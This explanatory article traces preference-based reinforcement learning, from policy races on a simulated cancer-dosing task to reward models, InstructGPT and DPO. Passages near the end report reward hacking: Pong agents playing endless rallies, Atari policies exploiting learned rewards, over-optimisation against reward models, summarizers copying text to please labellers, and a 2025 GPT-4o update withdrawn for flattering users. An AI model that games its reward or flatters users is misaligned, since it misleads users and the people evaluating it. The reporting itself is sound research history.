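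Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, reduced the number of comparisons needed for a nearly correct Plackett–Luce ranking from order K log² K to order K log K, assuming that the ratio between any two skills stays below a fixed limit. They proved that, under this assumption, no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The proof also covers judges who pick a favourite from a larger group, so showing a judge ten options at once instead of two reduces the number of questions by at most a constant factor in the worst case. Larger groups did reduce the number of questions in their experiments.

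The table compares how the number of comparisons grows with K when the required precision stays fixed.

| Assumption | Goal | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Best few by Copeland score | K² |
| Strong transitivity | Nearly best option | K |
| Strong transitivity | Nearly correct ranking | K² |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Nearly correct ranking | K log K · (log log K)³ |
| Mallows | Best option | K log K |
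| Mallows | Full ranking | K log² K |
| Plackett–Luce | Nearly best option | K log K |
| Plackett–Luce, bounded skill ratios | Nearly correct ranking | K log K |

Exact ranking can take many comparisons even under the Plackett–Luce model. Ren and colleagues point out that if K skill values must fit into a fixed range, some will be only about 1/K apart, and separating two options that close takes at least on the order of K² comparisons. Ranking with few comparisons under this model therefore depends on tolerating small errors as well as on the assumption about preferences.

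These assumptions probably wouldn't have helped policy search much. Only the number of comparisons grows quadratically, and comparisons took negligible effort in the journal article's experiments. The number of rollouts grows roughly in proportion to K even without assumptions, because the race reuses each policy's trajectories in all its contests. The groups are also small. Merge sort needs at most 14 contests to order seven policies, compared with 21 for all the pairs. With 1,000 options, it needs at most 8,977 instead of 499,500, so assumptions save much more when ranking 1,000 search results than in one generation of an evolution strategy.

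The guarantees also depend on assumptions that are questionable for policies. All the models in the table exclude circles such as the one between A, B and C, which the Copeland score was meant to handle. The Mallows model also excludes close contests, although an evolution strategy produces more of them as its candidates become similar.

### Accepting less certainty

Accepting a less exact result also saves comparisons. In their 2014 rank elicitation paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used two tolerances when ranking all the options. If the margin in a contest is below the first, ε, the contest counts as too close to decide. The second, ρ, limits the error in the final ranking. With ρ = 3, at most two pairs can be in the wrong order or, by another measure, no option can be more than two places from its correct position.

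They tested this on the same eight football teams with δ = 0.1 and compared their method with one that kept sampling every pair. The table shows the average reduction in comparisons over 100 runs.

| ε | ρ | Copeland, pairs in wrong order | Copeland, largest shift | Sum of expectations, pairs in wrong order | Sum of expectations, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 25% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
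| 0.1 | 3 | 44% | 44% | 25% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 49% | 64% | 25% | 32% |

Tolerance helps the Copeland ranking much more than the ranking by sum of expectations, because a close comparison can change a policy's Copeland score by a whole point but hardly affects its sum of expectations.

Their bound on the expected number of comparisons shrinks as ε grows. For Copeland rankings judged by the largest shift, each contest contributes 1/(Δ + ε)² instead of 1/Δ², and the bound leaves out some of the closest contests. With ε = 0.1, a contest at 55 percent contributes about 44 instead of 400. An exact tie, which would otherwise never end, contributes 100.

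Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose two changes to the policy search, raising δ and accepting an approximately correct selection. Raising δ would probably save few rollouts, although they expect it to shorten a race significantly. In the formula, δ appears inside a logarithm, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the number of rollouts needed to settle a contest by only about 8 percent. Accepting an approximately correct selection is more promising because the tolerance for close contests acts directly on Δ.

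Stopping after a small, fixed number of rollouts and trusting the estimates would save more than either. If one policy beats another with probability 0.75, the majority of just three independent comparisons favours the better policy 84 percent of the time, while a race with the published settings would need more than 80 rollouts of each policy to decide between them. If the probability is 0.6, the majority of 100 independent comparisons is right about 98 percent of the time, but the race would still be undecided.

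Later generations can correct occasional wrong choices, but too many of them would make the search wander, so the best number of rollouts depends on how much progress each generation makes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call finding this balance an interesting challenge.

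## How well did it work on the simulated cancer treatment task?

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested PB-EDPS on one task, choosing monthly drug doses for simulated cancer patients. They reported results in the workshop paper and, with different settings, in the journal article. PB-EDPS generally kept more patients alive than EDPS, which runs the same search with a numerical reward. This is weak evidence for learning from comparisons in general, because the task is very simple and the preference rule nearly ranks policies by survival alone.

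### The simulated patients

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) wrote the simulator for *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, to show how a program could find good dosing rules from trial data. It represents a generic cancer rather than a specific one. Two numbers describe a patient: tumour size M, and toxicity W, which is higher the worse the patient feels. Both start at random values between 0 and 2. At the start of each of six months the policy chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two numbers change as follows:

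W(t+1) = W(t) + 0.1 · max(M(t), M(0)) + 1.2 · (D(t) − 0.5)

M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.15 · max(W(t), W(0)) − 1.2 · (D(t) − 0.5)

If the tumour reaches zero, the patient is cured and the tumour never returns. With the constants that later papers used, the chance of dying in a given month is

1 − exp(−exp(−4 + W + M))

which is 13 percent when toxicity and tumour size add up to 2, and 63 percent when they add up to 4.

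These equations make the task simpler than it looks. While the patient has a tumour, each extra bit of drug increases toxicity by exactly as much as it shrinks the tumour, and the risk of death depends only on the sum of toxicity and tumour size. So apart from the small growth terms, the dose makes no difference to the risk until it cures the patient. After that, the policy can cut the dose and let toxicity fall. One of Zhao and colleagues' example patients received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, was tumour-free in the third month, and then received almost nothing.

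Zhao and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns a value function, to train a policy on 1,000 simulated patients who had received random doses. About 44 percent of new patients survived six months under the learned policy, compared with 38 percent under the best constant dose, 0.4. Only 0.3 percent survived under the full dose, because it kept raising toxicity after the tumour had gone.

### Replacing the reward with a preference rule

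Zhao and colleagues gave −60 points for a death. For each month that a patient survived, they gave

- 15 points if there was no tumour left, 5 if the tumour had shrunk by at least 0.5, and −5 if it had grown by at least 0.5;
- 5 points if toxicity had fallen by at least 0.5, and −5 if it had risen by at least 0.5.

They set a high penalty for death because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials. They also wrote that it was unclear how other numbers would change the resulting treatments. Fürnkranz and colleagues later reported this as an admission that the numbers strongly influence the results, which is a stronger claim than the original.

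Even with a high penalty for death, this reward can score a patient who dies above one who survives. Suppose the drug removes a tiny tumour in the first month, toxicity never changes much, and the patient dies in the sixth month. Five months without a tumour add 75 points and the death subtracts 60, leaving 15. A patient who survives all six months with a stable tumour and stable toxicity scores 0.

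Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the points with a rule for comparing two patients' trajectories:

1. If only one patient survives, that trajectory is better.
2. If both die, neither is better.
3. If both survive, the better trajectory is the one with both the lower peak toxicity and the smaller final tumour. A tie on one of these is allowed. If each trajectory is better on one of them, neither is preferred.

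They used this rule to test preference-based policy iteration (PBPI), the action-ranking method described earlier. In each sampled state, the program compared every pair of doses using ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference only if the difference was statistically significant. In 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy led to a significantly lower risk of death than constant or random doses.

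### The 2013 results

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the same rule for PB-EDPS and compared it with EDPS, SARSA, PBPI, and simple policies that gave a constant or random dose. EDPS and SARSA both used the numerical reward. SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned a value for each dose in each region of the state space.

PB-EDPS and EDPS both searched for policies of the form

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁M + θ₂W)))

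A positive θ₁ raises the dose when the tumour is large, and a negative θ₂ lowers it when toxicity is high. Each learning method had 5,000 rollouts, and each rollout simulated one patient. The researchers then tested the resulting policy on 300 new patients and repeated the whole process 100 times. The table shows the share of patients who died.

| Method | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
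| PB-EDPS | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| PBPI | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| EDPS | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Constant dose 0.4 | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| SARSA | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random dose | 35.5% | 78.5% |
| Constant dose 0.7 | 38.3% | 76.6% |
| Constant dose 0.1 | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Constant dose 1.0 | 44.8% | 99.9% |

The most informative comparison is between PB-EDPS and EDPS, because they used the same policies, search procedure and settings. PB-EDPS's death rate was 7.4 percentage points lower than EDPS's at six months and 1.3 points lower at twelve months, when PBPI did slightly better than either. The paper does not report how much death rates varied between training runs, so the small differences at twelve months may not be reliable.

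SARSA was a weak baseline here, since at six months more patients died under its policy than under a constant dose of 0.4. SARSA and PBPI could choose only from the four doses in the table, while the evolved policies could give any dose in between. The comparison left out APRIL, a method that learns a utility function from comparisons, although its developers had used the same simulator in 2012.

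Busa-Fekete and colleagues emphasised that PB-EDPS was on the Pareto front, meaning that no other method had both lower average toxicity and smaller tumours. This is easy to achieve when the two goals conflict. In the earlier test by Fürnkranz and colleagues, all four constant doses and even random dosing were on the front. The workshop paper adds that PB-EDPS stays on the front when death rate counts as a third criterion. But adding a criterion can't remove any policy from the front, barring exact ties, because another method then has to match it on three criteria instead of two.

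Fürnkranz and colleagues applied a stricter test, checking whether a policy did better than giving each patient one of two constant doses at random. Such a mixture can produce average results anywhere on the line between the results of the two doses. Their learned policy did better than any such mixture, but random dosing did not. Neither paper on PB-EDPS reports this test.

### The 2014 results

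The journal article repeated the experiment with several changes.

| | Workshop paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per search | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of treatment | 6 and 12 months | 6 months |
| Candidates per generation | 6 | 7 |
| Initial step size | 2 | 10 |
| Accepted error probability δ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Starting cap on rollouts | 40 | 3 |
| Noise in the policy's measurements | yes | none mentioned |
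| Six-month survival | 55 to 79% | below 20%, then 15 to 45% |

The journal article has two entries in the last row because it used two versions of the simulator. In the first, which used the formula for the risk of death given above, fewer than one patient in five survived under any method. SARSA learned fastest and ended with about the same total reward as the other methods, except for PBPI, which earned less. During the first 4,000 rollouts, patients survived more often under PB-EDPS and PBPI than under the reward-based methods.

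With so many deaths, the preference rule provided little information. If a share p of patients die, at least p² of all comparisons are between two deaths and have no winner. At 85 percent mortality, that is 72 percent of comparisons. The researchers therefore changed the risk of death to

1 − exp(−exp(−8 + 1.5 · (W + M)))

In this version, a patient whose toxicity and tumour size add up to 4 has a 13 percent risk of dying that month instead of 63 percent. PB-EDPS and PBPI had the best survival of all methods and learned faster, but they earned no more reward than constant or random doses. Every ten extra survivors per hundred patients reduce the average penalty for deaths by 6 points per patient, so the preference-based policies must have lost about as many points on tumour size and toxicity as they gained on survival.

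The absolute survival rates cannot be compared across papers. A constant dose of 0.4 saved 38 percent of patients in the original study, 68 percent in the workshop paper and fewer than 20 percent in the first version in the journal article. The workshop paper does not give its constants, so the cause is unclear. The formulas in the journal article also differ from the original. The growth rates 0.1 and 0.15 are swapped, and a patient earns five points whenever toxicity rises by less than 0.5 and another five whenever tumour size rises by less than 0.5. These may only be printing errors, but they make the experiment harder to reproduce.

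### The races could hardly settle anything

A trajectory can win a comparison only if its patient survives, so a policy that saves at most 20 percent of its patients wins at most 20 percent of its comparisons. Counting each undecided comparison as half a win, its win probability is at most 0.6. At 45 percent survival, the maximum is 0.725. The preference-based race needs an estimate of about 0.73 to settle a contest, even at its cap, so it could have settled almost no contests in either version of the task.

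EDPS was probably in the same position. Total rewards can range from −110 to 120. If the value-based race used this full range, two policies' averages would have to differ by almost 100 points after 100 rollouts for the race to separate them. The averages in the article's plots all lie between −70 and −10, so they differ by at most 60 points.

PB-EDPS still learned, so its program probably ranked undecided policies by their estimated win probabilities. If so, the results are evidence that a search can make progress by counting wins in samples of up to 100 rollouts, but they don't test the race's statistical guarantee or whether it saves rollouts by stopping early.

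The problem is worse in the workshop paper's twelve-month task. The paper's description of the race does not include half points, and a policy must win clearly more than half of all comparisons to beat another. About 70 percent of patients die, so even a policy that won every comparison in which its patient survived would win only about 30 percent overall.

### Did the reward miss the real objective?

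The authors concluded from the version with fewer deaths that the reward "cannot truly express the real objective". The results support a narrower claim, that maximising this particular reward was not the same as maximising survival. Policies trained on it saved fewer patients than policies trained on the preference rule.

However, the preference rule itself puts survival first, so it is no surprise that methods trained on it did well on survival. If patients die with probability p under one policy and q under another, the first policy's win probability is

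½ + ½ · [ (q − p) + (1 − p)(1 − q) · g ]

where g measures its advantage in toxicity and tumour size among pairs in which both patients survive, from −1 to 1. The first term is simply the difference in survival. When 85 percent of patients die under both policies, the factor in front of g is about 0.02, so toxicity and tumour size hardly count. In the workshop paper's six-month task, where about 80 percent survived under PB-EDPS, the factor can exceed 0.6 and they matter much more.

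In the version with the most deaths, a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death would therefore have ranked policies almost exactly as the preference rule did. EDPS could have used this reward without changing the algorithm, or it could have used a larger penalty for death. With the original points, any penalty above 160 gives every survivor a higher total than every patient who dies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tried neither, so their experiments cannot separate the benefit of using comparisons from the benefit of giving survival more weight.

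Zhao and colleagues' Q-learning program used the original reward and still saved more patients than any constant dose. *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2023) returned to the single-drug dosing task and aimed for survival more directly, choosing its tuning parameters to maximise the probability of surviving the whole treatment.

Numbers can also express a strict order of priorities. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) fits an ordered list of rewards to comparisons, in which a later reward counts only if the earlier ones do not decide the comparison. In its cancer test, keeping the white blood cell count above a threshold came before other goals. A list like this could put survival before everything else. But a single number cannot reproduce the last part of the preference rule, which leaves two survivors unranked if one has lower toxicity and the other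 a smaller tumour.

### A small task with a programmed judge

The policy in the formula above has only two parameters. (Seven candidates per generation is the CMA-ES default for three parameters, so the journal version may have included a constant term.) With so few, random guessing might find a good policy, as it sometimes did on the car task, which also had two parameters. The cancer experiments included random doses but not random parameters, so it is unclear how much the evolutionary search contributed.

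The choice of settings probably did not favour PB-EDPS. The researchers tried different initial step sizes and values of δ for EDPS, chose the combination with the highest expected reward, and used it for both methods. PB-EDPS might have done better with settings tuned for it. EDPS might also have saved more patients if the researchers had tuned it for survival.

Each rollout stands for a patient, so running the search on real patients would mean treating up to 10,000 people, many with poor candidate policies. Zhao and colleagues' program learned from a single trial of 1,000 patients. PB-EDPS would therefore need a realistic simulator before anyone could use it in medicine.

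The programmed rule, rather than a doctor or patient, compared the trajectories, and its answers contained no mistakes or contradictions. A person would be less consistent, but could make distinctions that the rule ignores. For example, under the rule, a death in the first month and a death in the sixth are incomparable, and a cure cannot make up for a slight increase in toxicity.

*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), a paper on treatment planning, uses questionnaires to estimate how much each patient cares about effectiveness and toxicity. It allows these preferences to change during treatment and uses them as weights in a numerical utility.

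## Why did learned reward models win?

The main line of research on learning from comparisons fits a reward model to them, whereas the preference-based race works without numerical scores. The reward model can score any trajectory or answer, so a program can maximise the score with ordinary reinforcement learning and evaluate millions of new trajectories without asking the judge about them.

### Turning comparisons into scores

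Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two trajectories have scores R₁ and R₂, the probability that the judge prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent with a lead of one point, and 95 percent with a lead of three points. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The formula is also the Plackett–Luce model for pairs, with exp(R) as the skill.

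The program fits the model by searching for scores that make the judge's answers likely. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer the judge chose. If the model assigned one trajectory a 73 percent chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chooses it and 1.31 when the judge chooses the other. The program then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a larger change the more the result contradicts the prediction. A trajectory's score is often the sum of scores for its steps, and the fitted step scores are then the reward function that nobody could write by hand.

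The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. If they choose one run over another in 73 of 100 cases, the runs' scores differ by one point. If they choose it every time, a larger gap always fits better, so the gap depends on the limits the designer places on the scores. If a doctor always prefers survival to death, and mild nausea to severe nausea, these answers alone give no evidence that death is the greater harm. Comparisons that trade one harm against the other would show that it is, but not by how much. The penalty for a patient's death therefore still depends partly on the designer.

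### From a maze to InstructGPT

The idea is older than the preference-based race. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a simulated robot demonstrated one policy at a time, and a programmed expert ranked each demonstration against the earlier ones. The learning algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into several hundred typical conditions, and scored a policy by a weighted sum of the time spent in each. It fitted the weights with a ranking method designed to produce a clear margin between the scores of winner and loser, rather than with the Bradley–Terry formula. An evolution strategy then searched for a policy with a high total of score and novelty bonus, and the robot demonstrated the best one found. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average.

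The follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), chose each demonstration by how much the expert's answer was likely to help. The expert, again a program, only had to compare it with the best one so far. On the car in the valley and the simulated cancer treatment, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that had started from an expert's own demonstration. It also stayed far ahead of CMA-ES, but this is weak evidence against evolutionary search, because with default settings CMA-ES would have updated its mean only once on the car after 15 demonstrations and not at all on the cancer task. It updates only after a full generation, which is 14 policies for the car's 37 parameters and 21 for the cancer policy's 397.

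Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked an expert to compare short clips that began in the same state, rather than whole trajectories. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do, and they inferred that policy from the answers without fitting a reward. Choosing the questions helped a great deal on some tasks. On the car, 50 selected questions did as well as more than 500 random ones, while on a swinging two-part robot 25 random questions were enough. These numbers are probably optimistic, because the simulated expert answered according to the same model that was used to infer the policy.

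By 2016 the method no longer needed a simulator that could restart from any state. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) ran ten trajectories per round and asked for one comparison of whole trajectories, or two in the first round, for a total of about 15 to 40 simulated comparisons per task. On the two-part robot, the median result after 15 rounds was about 211 steps, compared with 385 for an older preference-based method.

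*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach widely known. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. While the policy learned from the predicted reward, the contractors compared new clips and the reward model learned from their answers. The researchers averaged several reward models and assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

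With 700 human comparisons per task, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The human-feedback results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little. More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

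*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined preferences with human demonstrations. The resulting agents beat pure imitation on seven of nine games and achieved superhuman scores on two, though they were trained without the games' own scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, using about 5,000 comparisons for writing in a given style and 60,000 for summaries. Hired labellers chose the best of four texts, and the researchers agreed with their choice only 38 percent of the time on one style task and 46 percent on summaries, compared with 25 percent by chance.

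*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap too much to count as separate evidence, and when the researchers shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

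| Work | What the judge compared | Judge | Comparisons | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Whole demonstrations | Simulated | Ranking of 39 in the maze | 121 parameters |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole demonstrations | Simulated | About 15 | 37 and 397 parameters |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Short clips from one state | Simulated | 25 to several hundred | 12 to 100 parameters |
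| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole trajectories | Simulated | About 15 to 40 | No fixed number |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Human | 700 to 5,500 | Deep networks |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Whole answers | Human | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Up to 175 billion parameters |

### Without the model, but with the formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a language model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the InstructGPT objective, which is a high score r minus a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference model. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

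π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp( r(answer) / β )

Solving for r gives

r(answer) = β · ln( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. The resulting loss depends on the language model's own probabilities, and training on it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, a one-point lead in reward means the odds of the preferred answer over the other have risen by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of an answer is a product over hundreds of words.

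DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes that each answer has an implicit score. It therefore cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

By 2025, developers were combining several methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that January, learned mathematics and programming from automatic checks of its answers, and used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models were also being trained on more data. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) was trained on 26 million comparisons, which people and language models had selected together. In 2026, researchers were still working on the Nash-style methods described earlier, which do not use a single score. Comparisons are still widely used, but they are no longer the only source of feedback. The leading companies publish few details of their training, so it is hard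 to say how much each method contributes to their current models.

### Comparisons that outlive the policies

In a race, each comparison gives information only about the two policies that produced the trajectories, so the program has to start again with each new generation of policies. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) objects that comparing policies directly requires a great many preferences, because every new pair of policies needs new ones. It adds that methods that ask about every possible pair of trajectories ignore how much harder a judgment can be to obtain than a rollout. Wirth and the three coauthors had all worked on competing methods, but the objection follows from the algorithm itself.

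A reward model retains what it learns from earlier comparisons. In the high-mortality version of the cancer task, most comparisons had no winner, but a reward model could have learned from the rest that survival matters most and applied this to every later patient.

In 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggested a surrogate judge, which would also reuse old comparisons, and pointed to early work on the idea from 2013. The judge could be a model that takes two trajectories and predicts the winner, rather than a reward model, so it could also represent circular preferences.

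The best evidence for reuse comes from the maze, where Akrour and colleagues compared two versions of the same kind of evolution strategy. The version that used a learned score needed 39 demonstrations to reach the goal, while the version that asked the expert about the candidates directly needed 140. On a task in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the version with the learned score was about ten times faster.

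The program needed fewer judgments than the direct version but many more rollouts. Between demonstrations, it tried 70 policies that the expert never saw, so 39 demonstrations required roughly 2,600 runs, compared with about 140 for the direct version. This tradeoff is worthwhile when runs are easy to do and a person has to judge them, but it might not be on a fragile robot.

Reuse has limits. When the program predicted the score from the policy's 121 parameters instead of the robot's behaviour, it did no better than asking the expert directly. Comparisons can also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues tested a version that collected all its comparisons at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, this version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had not been trained on the situations that the improved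 policy reached.

The best-supported explanation for the shift is that reward models allow comparisons to be reused, but methods that don't fit a separate reward model can reuse them too. Wilson and colleagues reused every comparison without fitting a reward, and DPO reuses comparisons of responses that other models wrote.

### Which step was good?

A judgment of a whole trajectory does not identify which actions made it better or worse. Racing works without this information because it only involves choosing which policy to keep, but it gains very little information from each run. For example, if a robot walks well for nine seconds and then falls, a judge's preference for another run does not show that the first nine seconds were fine.

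A reward model that scores each step can separate the good parts of a run from the bad. If people prefer many clips of steady walking to clips of falling, the model gives walking steps high scores and falling steps low ones. The policy can then improve a run that ends in a fall without losing the walking that came before it. Christiano and colleagues found that clips worked much better than single frames for the same number of questions. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame.

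This helps explain the success on robots and video games, but it cannot explain InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's reward model gives one score to a complete answer, much as the early systems by Akrour and colleagues scored whole demonstrations. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to determine which words helped. It could do the same with any other score for the answer, including the share of comparisons the answer wins.

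### Few parameters or many?

The policy for the cancer task had only two or three parameters. Wirth and colleagues wrote in their survey that direct policy search typically works for fewer than a hundred. CMA-ES is especially hard to use with large networks because its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning were already training large networks by following gradients.

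The limit applies to CMA-ES, not to evolution strategies in general. In March 2017, three months before Christiano and colleagues' paper, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI published *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They dropped the covariance matrix and spread the rollouts over many computers. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes. On Atari, their method used three to ten times as much data as a standard gradient method to reach similar scores. It also replaced the returns with ranks before each update, so, like CMA-ES, it needed only the order of the candidates.

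In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They adjusted all of each model's parameters, up to eight billion, using only 30 candidates per generation. On an arithmetic puzzle, their method beat the standard reinforcement learning methods they tested.

In both cases a program supplied the scores. A person ranking 30 language models by comparing each pair once would have to make 435 judgments per generation, and one comparison per pair is far too few to tell similar models apart. The number of judgments, rather than the number of parameters, is therefore what makes it hard to evolve large models from human preferences. A reward model would remove this obstacle, and an evolution strategy can use one, as Akrour and colleagues did in 2011.

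Training by gradient does not require a learned reward model either. Self-play preference optimization trains neural networks by gradient and uses the share of wins as the reward. The size of modern networks therefore explains why researchers stopped using CMA-ES for this purpose, but not why they chose to learn reward models.

### A few seconds per judgment

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question about the short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time. Five thousand answers took about five hours, which would cost roughly 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about 25 dollars. With the two costs so similar, there was little reason to reduce the number of questions further.

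A race could not easily use this. It could count wins between random clips, but a driver who crashes once an hour and is otherwise slightly faster would win almost every clip. A reward model that adds up scores for each step can account for the crashes if the comparisons include some of them and the model scores them low enough.

Short clips may have been too confusing to judge on Q*bert. They also matter less for language models, because labellers read complete answers, which takes longer than watching a two-second video. Like credit for individual steps, the time saved by short clips probably explains the breakthrough of 2017 better than the success of chatbots.

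Learned reward models also had a practical advantage, because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. Christiano and colleagues took two existing algorithms with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks, and changed only one setting. The survey similarly argues that reward-like scores let researchers use the progress the field has already made. Races need their own methods, which few people were improving.

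### Nobody ran the contest

No published experiment seems to compare the preference-based race with a learned reward model on the same task. The maze experiment comes closest, but its direct version used judgments of single demonstrations and had no race. Both groups used the cancer task, but they set it up differently. In APRIL's version, treatment lasted twelve months, every patient started in the same condition, and the judge preferred the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used random starting conditions and put survival first.

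Wirth and colleagues concluded in 2017 that they could not compare the algorithms satisfactorily because almost every paper changed the tasks in some way. The later self-play methods were tested against reward models, with mixed results, but they did not use races or evolution strategies. The reasons given here are therefore inferences from how the methods work and from experiments on parts of them.

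The field did not compare the two approaches and reject one. Christiano and colleagues discuss much earlier work and build openly on Akrour and colleagues, but they do not cite the race. If someone had tried the race with a surrogate judge and a larger network, the gap might have been smaller than the history suggests.

### What the scores get wrong

A reward model gives each trajectory a single score. According to the survey, such a score exists only if every pair of trajectories can be compared, and among the methods it covers, only the one by Busa-Fekete and colleagues could handle incomparable pairs. Christiano and colleagues left pairs out of the data when people said they could not compare them. This is harmless if the clips were unclear, but it loses information if each trajectory was better in a different way.

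The score also has to put all trajectories in one order, but this doesn't require a single order over policies. A reward model could reproduce every judgment about the outcomes of policies A, B and C even if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It would then choose the policy with the highest average score. That choice depends on the scale of the scores, which, as explained earlier, the judgments do not determine.

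A reward model cannot represent circular judgments about trajectories. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for each comparison.

Over-optimisation has caused more trouble in practice. A reward model is only accurate for trajectories similar to those that people compared, and maximising its score pushes the policy towards trajectories that it scores too highly. Pong's endless rallies are an early example, and Ibarz and colleagues reported more cases of policies exploiting a learned reward on Atari. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its answers and then optimised against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score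 rose at first and then fell. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the over-optimisation.

InstructGPT penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, which is meant to stop it before further optimisation makes it worse. DPO includes the same penalty, but Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that methods of this type also get worse with too much optimisation, sometimes before completing one pass through the data.

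The problem has also appeared in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users were rating single answers rather than comparing them, but the model had learned to score well on the measure in the same way.

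A race is less exposed to this because it asks the real judge about every generation, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. But it offers no protection if the judge is easy to fool. In the 2019 summarization experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the trained models mostly copied sentences from the text. Labellers rated the results highly, possibly because copying is an easy way to avoid mistakes and they were checking for little else. The paper warned that it had used the same labellers for training and for the final evaluation, which rewards a model for learning their quirks. A policy search that asked those labellers directly would have had the same incentive.

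## Where are whole policies still compared directly?

Many later methods ask a judge which of two whole runs was better, but few choose policies from the answers alone. Most fit a utility, a numerical score for each run or action, and use it to decide what to try next. The main exceptions are a 2020 theoretical algorithm and a 2026 robot study that applies CMA-ES to people's rankings.

### Guarantees for learning from compared runs

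Busa-Fekete and his co-authors could not prove that their search converges. Later theorists proved more by assuming that a score exists and mostly studying small problems with S states, A actions and H steps per run.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such guarantee. Their program maintains two probability distributions, one over how actions change the state and one over the reward for each action in each state. It repeats four steps:

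1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and rewards from the distributions, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Make a second draw and compute a second policy.
3. Run each policy once and ask which run was better.
4. Update both distributions.

Early draws differ widely, so the program tries very different policies. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the policies approach the best one.

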